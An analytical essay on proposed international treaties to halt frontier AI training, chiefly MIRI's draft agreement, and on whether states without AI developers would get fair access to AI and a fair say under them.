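Under the most detailed plan for a halt, excluded states, which have no frontier AI developers, would have no vote in the body that ordered it. The plan comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect AI far smarter than people to end human life if companies build it with present methods. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and control those above 10^22. Anyone training between those limits would have to report the code and data in advance and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

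The draft allows exemptions for medicine, but a university in Nairobi that wanted to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model for reading X-rays would need both the United States and China to approve one. The American-Chinese council in charge could also amend the whole agreement without anyone else's vote.

### What the drafts promise

Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. Their preamble includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". But they wrote no equivalent of the NPT's Article IV, and none of their fifteen articles obliges anyone to give a state AI services, chips or money.

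Scher and colleagues mention benefits elsewhere, but only as possibilities. In the main text they suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to join. An appendix describes how the agreement might grow in stages, with pooled resources that would spare countries the cost of their own AI programmes, but they call this path hypothetical and do not recommend it. In their notes on chips, the incentive to join is that a member may own and make chips "without a protective response from other states", a threat that the agreement itself creates. Private owners who hand in their chips could get more, since governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity.

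MIRI proposes more benefits in a later post about countries that stay outside. It recommends that members get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and that richer members give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. The United States, China and other large economies would do much of the early monitoring, which would make joining cheaper for small countries later. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside and refuse to sell them chips. The post is advice to negotiators, so members would have to provide the help only if the treaty required it, while the draft articles already ban selling chips to outsiders.

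An earlier draft treaty, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023, did have an article on benefits. States would undertake to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The article specifies no amount, supplier or deadline, and is weaker than Article IV of the NPT, which at least requires states that can help to do so. The draft's limit on computing was also much stricter, at 10^21 FLOP, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Sixteen H100 chips in use half the time would reach it in a day and a half, so the treaty would have affected many more universities and firms.

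*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits as the agreement by Scher and colleagues but gives other states more say. All members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy and adopt the budget. They would elect ten of the fifteen council members, and the other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Members would pay compulsory dues on a scale derived from the UN's. Contributions towards "beneficial uses of safe AI" would be voluntary, like those to the IAEA's technical cooperation fund.

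Two other proposals focus on how to stop the computing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested in January 2025 that governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Each large AI chip would stop working unless several international bodies signed a new permission every week. The cut would affect people who use AI as well as those who train it. If one chip in twenty kept running and owners sold the time to the highest bidder, rural clinics in poor countries would probably get none of it.

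*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would limit chip production, control exports, check who buys chips and require chips to have a licence to keep running. The framework's three functions are setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and do not include compensating states. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the pause to get its legitimacy from agreed standards and law. They cite COVID-19 vaccine coordination as one model for cooperation, but poorer countries received many of their doses late.

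Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for AI treaties published since 2023, but left out global inequality because those proposals did not directly address it. They recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause dangerous projects. The institutes they list are in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Such a network would have more members than a council of two, but at first it would exclude Africa, Latin America and South Asia.

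### Running models without being able to train them

A halt would leave existing models in use. Some are already beyond anyone's control because their developers published the files. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and a government with suitable chips can run them without asking either company. These models may be the most dependable benefit for many excluded states, even though no treaty promised them. States would depend on companies for access to the better models that those companies keep private, and a strict halt would produce no new ones to share. Under some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, one international laboratory would keep training above the limit and might have new systems to offer.

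The chips that run a model can also train one, and a small number of them could reach the banned amount of training within a few years. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second (989 trillion, in the number format that the draft agreement uses as its standard). Sixteen of them, in use half the time, would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, a quarter of the amount that would trigger the ban. In a coarser format the same chips run twice as fast, and Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of them could reach the ban in two years.

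The draft also sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of existing models. Sixteen chips running at half capacity would pass that in under five months. A government that wanted to serve millions of people might install 5,000 chips, which would cost about $156 million at the 2025 price and could pass the 10^24 limit in less than five days. Inspectors would have to treat a national AI service much as they treat an enrichment plant, because its operators could switch it to forbidden training within a week.

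Clusters too small to need inspection could meet some of a country's needs. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that a server with eight chips of a similar type produced an average of 14,800 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Two such servers would produce about 2.6 billion tokens a day, or roughly 250 for each person in a country of 10 million, enough for a long paragraph. DeepSeek's servers worked in a large, carefully tuned system, so an isolated pair would probably do worse, but a health ministry could still do useful work with its sixteen chips.

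Small private clusters would mostly be unable to replace their chips, because under the draft inspectors would track every new AI chip until someone installed it in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years. After that, most people would depend on large data centres that inspectors watch.

Access would therefore probably come as a service from monitored centres, many of them abroad, much as fuel banks offer reactor fuel without the means to enrich it. A host can stop an online service far more quickly than a fuel supplier can shut down a reactor. The draft would also make it easy to stop a member's chip supply. A technical body would have to approve each delivery. It would normally do so, but either the United States or China could veto its decision. The council might also gain the power to disable chips remotely. Both countries would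 have to agree to use it, which gives a state some protection unless both want to punish it.

### When a state would join

Whether a government should accept such an offer depends on how likely the benefits are to arrive. A simple rule, illustrated here with invented numbers, shows how the considerations combine.

A state joins if pA + X is at least F + D. A is the value of the access that members promise, and p is the chance that they deliver it. X is the penalty for staying out, such as a trade ban. F is the value the state gives up by joining, and D is the harm from depending on foreign suppliers. The rule leaves out safety because a state without frontier developers would usually benefit from any safety the halt provides whether or not it joined.

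Suppose A is 10, F is 5 and D is 1, and there is no penalty. Then 10p must be at least 6, so the state joins willingly only if it thinks the chance of delivery is at least 0.6. At p = 0.5 the promise is worth 5, so the state would join only if the penalty were at least 1. It would then be joining under pressure, but its signature would look the same. A long list of members would therefore not show that they thought the terms were fair.

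Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and even a small yearly risk of losing access adds up over that time. Suppose the halt lasts twenty years and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the suppliers cut the state off for good. On average, the state would receive about 61 per cent of the promised access, just above the 60 per cent it needs. If the yearly risk were 10 per cent, the average would fall to about 40 per cent, and the other members would need a penalty of 2 to keep the state willing to join.

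The risk may well rise once the state has given up its chips, because it then has less to bargain with and the draft makes leaving difficult. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and use that year to move its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the council approved, or else destroy them. It would then be unable to buy replacements from members. Suppose the suppliers cut its access to a fifth of what they promised. Staying would still be worth 1 (2 for the access, less 1 for dependence), while leaving would bring back none of the chips. The suppliers could work this out too. A sensible government would therefore judge the offer by the p it expected after surrendering its chips, not by the goodwill shown at signing.

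F can also include a penalty for staying out. In the example, F is 5 because members refuse to sell chips to outsiders, who can then do little with AI on their own. If outsiders could buy chips as easily as they do now, F might be 9, and the state would join willingly only if delivery were certain (p = 1). The chip ban therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 4, although diplomats might describe access to chips as a reward for joining.

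The rule treats governments as if they only compare gains and losses, but people also reject offers that insult them. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Players often refuse a share below about a fifth, even though accepting would leave them better off. Governments may not behave like laboratory subjects, but India's rejection of the NPT was somewhat similar. A halt whose terms narrowly pass the joining test could still fail if governments find those terms insulting.

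### What people count as legitimate

Surveys and experiments on perceived legitimacy suggest that benefits help but do not replace a fair procedure. In the most relevant experiment, published in 2019, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States varying descriptions of how international organisations make decisions and what they achieve, then measured their confidence in those organisations. People responded to fairness and democratic qualities as well as to effectiveness.

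Soetkin Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg studied leaders, whose views matter more for whether a state signs. Between 2017 and 2019 they surveyed 860 people in politics, government, business, the media and other fields about the International Monetary Fund, the UN Security Council and the UN climate convention. Those who were more satisfied with an organisation's democracy, effectiveness and fairness thought it more legitimate. Satisfaction explained their views more consistently than whether they expected to gain from the organisation. Because this is a survey, satisfaction may partly result from already approving of the organisation. But the finding fits the experiment, and it counts against a plan that offers services from a council of two.

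In 2012, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Support fell as the cost to households rose, but increased with the number of countries taking part. Voters in rich countries, who would pay for the benefits, might therefore support a broad halt more readily than a narrow one, and might accept some cost to make it broad.

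No published study seems to have tested whether people in excluded states would find a compute halt more legitimate if they were guaranteed access to AI. In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues set out an agenda for studying the global governance of AI, including what justice and democracy would require of it. Most pollsters ask only whether people want limits. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The United States has the most frontier developers, and the institute did not ask respondents how other countries should be treated. A useful experiment would be to describe the same halt to people in Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia, and vary whether their country received AI services, a vote, both or neither.

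### Why the bargain could be fair

Most excluded states have no plans to train a model above 10^24 FLOP, so a ban would stop little of what their companies do. In return they would be safer, if the danger is real. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. For a country of 50 million, a halt that reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of 500,000 lives, a greater benefit than any plausible subsidy for chatbots.

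A government that accepts those estimates already has a strong reason to support a halt, on the performance route to legitimacy. The promise of access matters more to governments that doubt them. To a sceptical minister in Jakarta or Lagos, a halt might look like a way for the two leaders to protect their position, with extinction as the excuse. Reliable services would benefit her country even if the experts were wrong. The leaders would also have to give something up to provide them, which would make it harder to dismiss their warnings as self-interest.

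A halt should be compared with what excluded states would get without one. They would not necessarily get better models each year. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. A halt would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, and downloadable models would remain available. An excluded state might reasonably prefer a fixed gap to one that widened every year, especially if its own firms could keep adapting existing models to local languages.

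The draft leaves some room for that work by permitting and encouraging research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. A team in Accra could build a crop-disease detector with a small training run, without needing approval.

### What access would not repair

The claim that excluded states give up little is weaker for countries that want to build their own AI. Engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. Some designs use only part of the model at each step and need much less. Depending on its design, India's Sarvam model, which has 105 billion parameters, would therefore be either banned or subject to American and Chinese approval. India would give up the AI industry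 it has begun to build, while a country like Malawi would mostly lose opportunities in the distant future.

The limits could also tighten after a state had joined. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, the council would need to lower the limit to about 10^23 FLOP to block the same models. To prevent this, the draft would restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. That would protect the limit but close off much of the field to young researchers everywhere. The draft would also restrict the design of more efficient chips, one of the main ways running a model might become cheaper for poor countries.

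A member would also struggle to build its own chip factory. Every country on the council would have to consent to a sale of chip-making equipment, even to a member, and would weigh the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. The worry is reasonable, as it was for enrichment plants, but acting on it would probably leave chip factories only in the countries that already have them.

Excluded states would depend on the council politically as well as economically. Either Washington or Beijing could block a chip delivery, so a state that angered one could not count on the other for help. The two are also rivals, and if their relations broke down, the service could fail for reasons unrelated to the excluded states. In the joining rule, this would lower p for all of them at once, so a state could not protect itself by behaving well.

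Access also gives members no say over the limits. An excluded state could recommend an amendment, but the council would not have to adopt it. Every three years the council would invite all members to a conference on how the agreement was working, where they could raise complaints but not make decisions. A conference that the council can ignore does very little to meet Buchanan and Keohane's test of contestable terms. In the draft's favour, only council members would pay compulsory dues, so poor states would not have to fund inspections that they had no vote on, though they would not control the budget either.

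The hardest case is a state that never joins. Under the ordinary law of treaties, an agreement creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The draft would still let members act against any country if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. They would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but could go on to sabotage or bomb the country's facilities. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence, which they argue may have to cover action before an attack. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The treaty's council would review each strike afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could prevent a finding against itself.

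Giving a state a share of the benefits would not mean it had consented to the halt. The best argument for binding an unwilling state is the duty of rescue, which is strongest when the burden is small. To rely on it, members would have to keep the burden on non-members low by letting them buy AI services and use safe models. MIRI's plan does the opposite and makes it burdensome to stay outside. Reserving benefits for members gives other states a reason to join, but it weakens the claim that those who refuse are being treated fairly. The designers of a halt would have to decide which benefits they were willing to give every state, including those that rejected it.

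### Making the promise harder to break

One remedy is to let some duties lapse if access stops. The Montreal Protocol has such a rule, but copying it directly would be dangerous for AI. A missed ozone target does limited damage, and a country can make it up later. If the danger from AI is as great as the plan's supporters think, nobody should be free to train a forbidden model because they lost access. Only duties that can lapse without creating that danger should do so. For example, after sixty days without service, a state might be free to take back its surrendered chips to run existing models under inspection, or to stop paying its dues.

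The lapse would also need to hurt the other side. India and China could have undone the ozone agreement by making more CFCs, and donors knew it. Most excluded states could not train a frontier model even if they were free to, so threatening to stop cooperating would give them little leverage. The exceptions are mostly rich states that host large data centres or control part of the chip supply, such as the Gulf monarchies, South Korea and the Netherlands. Poor states would have to bargain as a group, or rely on a halt being harder to police when many states defect.

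Holding capacity in several countries would protect access better than a treaty clause. The AI equivalent of the fuel stock at Tarapur would be a copy of the model and the chips to run it, kept in a building the user controls. Scher and colleagues describe a way to make this safer. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so engineers could link the chips with cables that are fast enough to run the model but slow enough to hinder training. Inspectors would check the cables. The cluster would then be closer to a stock of reactor fuel than to an enrichment plant, although new methods might make training practical on such a cluster.

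Two obstacles remain. Companies guard the files of their best models, and the draft agreement would not make them share those files, so a centre in Nairobi might have to run somewhat older or less capable models. Local control would also lose its purpose if a council could switch the centre off remotely. Scher and colleagues mention that governments could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. This arrangement could also help the recipients. If the United States and China each depended on some data centres in Brazil or Indonesia, the host countries could withhold access to them.

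Buterin proposed weekly permissions for chips, with signatures that would not identify any particular chip, so the signing bodies would have to permit all of them or none. A supplier could not then cut off one disobedient government without also stopping its own data centres. This is the most direct answer to selective withdrawal, but inspectors who found one country secretly training a forbidden model would need another way to stop it, such as seizing the chips. The scheme also would not prevent a company from closing a customer's account.

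Prepaid funds would solve the problem of donors losing interest. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan had its money and uranium before anyone asked for help, whereas the Cali Fund had to wait for companies to volunteer. At the 2025 price, the $3 billion that the UN Secretary-General wants for AI in poorer countries would buy about 96,000 H100s, or 800 for each of 120 countries, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. A cluster of 800 chips could support a useful public service, but it would be fifty times the largest size that the draft leaves uninspected.

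The fund should hold chips, long-term computing contracts and copies of models as well as cash, because a buyer with money still needs permission to buy. India was willing to pay for its fuel, but the licence was the problem. The fund would also need regular refilling, because chips lose much of their value within a few years, whereas uranium in a sealed cylinder stays useful for decades. A halt might slow this loss by holding back new designs, but the chips would still wear out. Donors would therefore have to pay for several generations of chips in advance, or accept a binding schedule of payments that the recipients could enforce.

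Giving excluded states a vote would address the complaint that the other remedies do not. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, eight votes are a majority on the council and nobody has a veto, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept this because it would give the elected members real power. Scher and colleagues replaced it with a council of those two countries, partly because a small group can act quickly and because no halt is possible without both. They leave room to add members, but only states with significant power or leverage over AI development are likely to get a seat.

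A vote limited to benefits would have a better chance. It could follow the ozone fund's rule, which requires majorities of both developing and developed countries, and would cover how to spend the money, who receives chips, and whether a supplier had a good reason to cut someone off. The council would keep control of the training limits and inspections. Excluded states could then stop a supplier from using the service to coerce them, but they could not weaken the ban. However, the United States and China alone would still decide how dangerous a model had to be before the ban applied, and a government that did not trust them to decide that would have little more reason to accept the halt.
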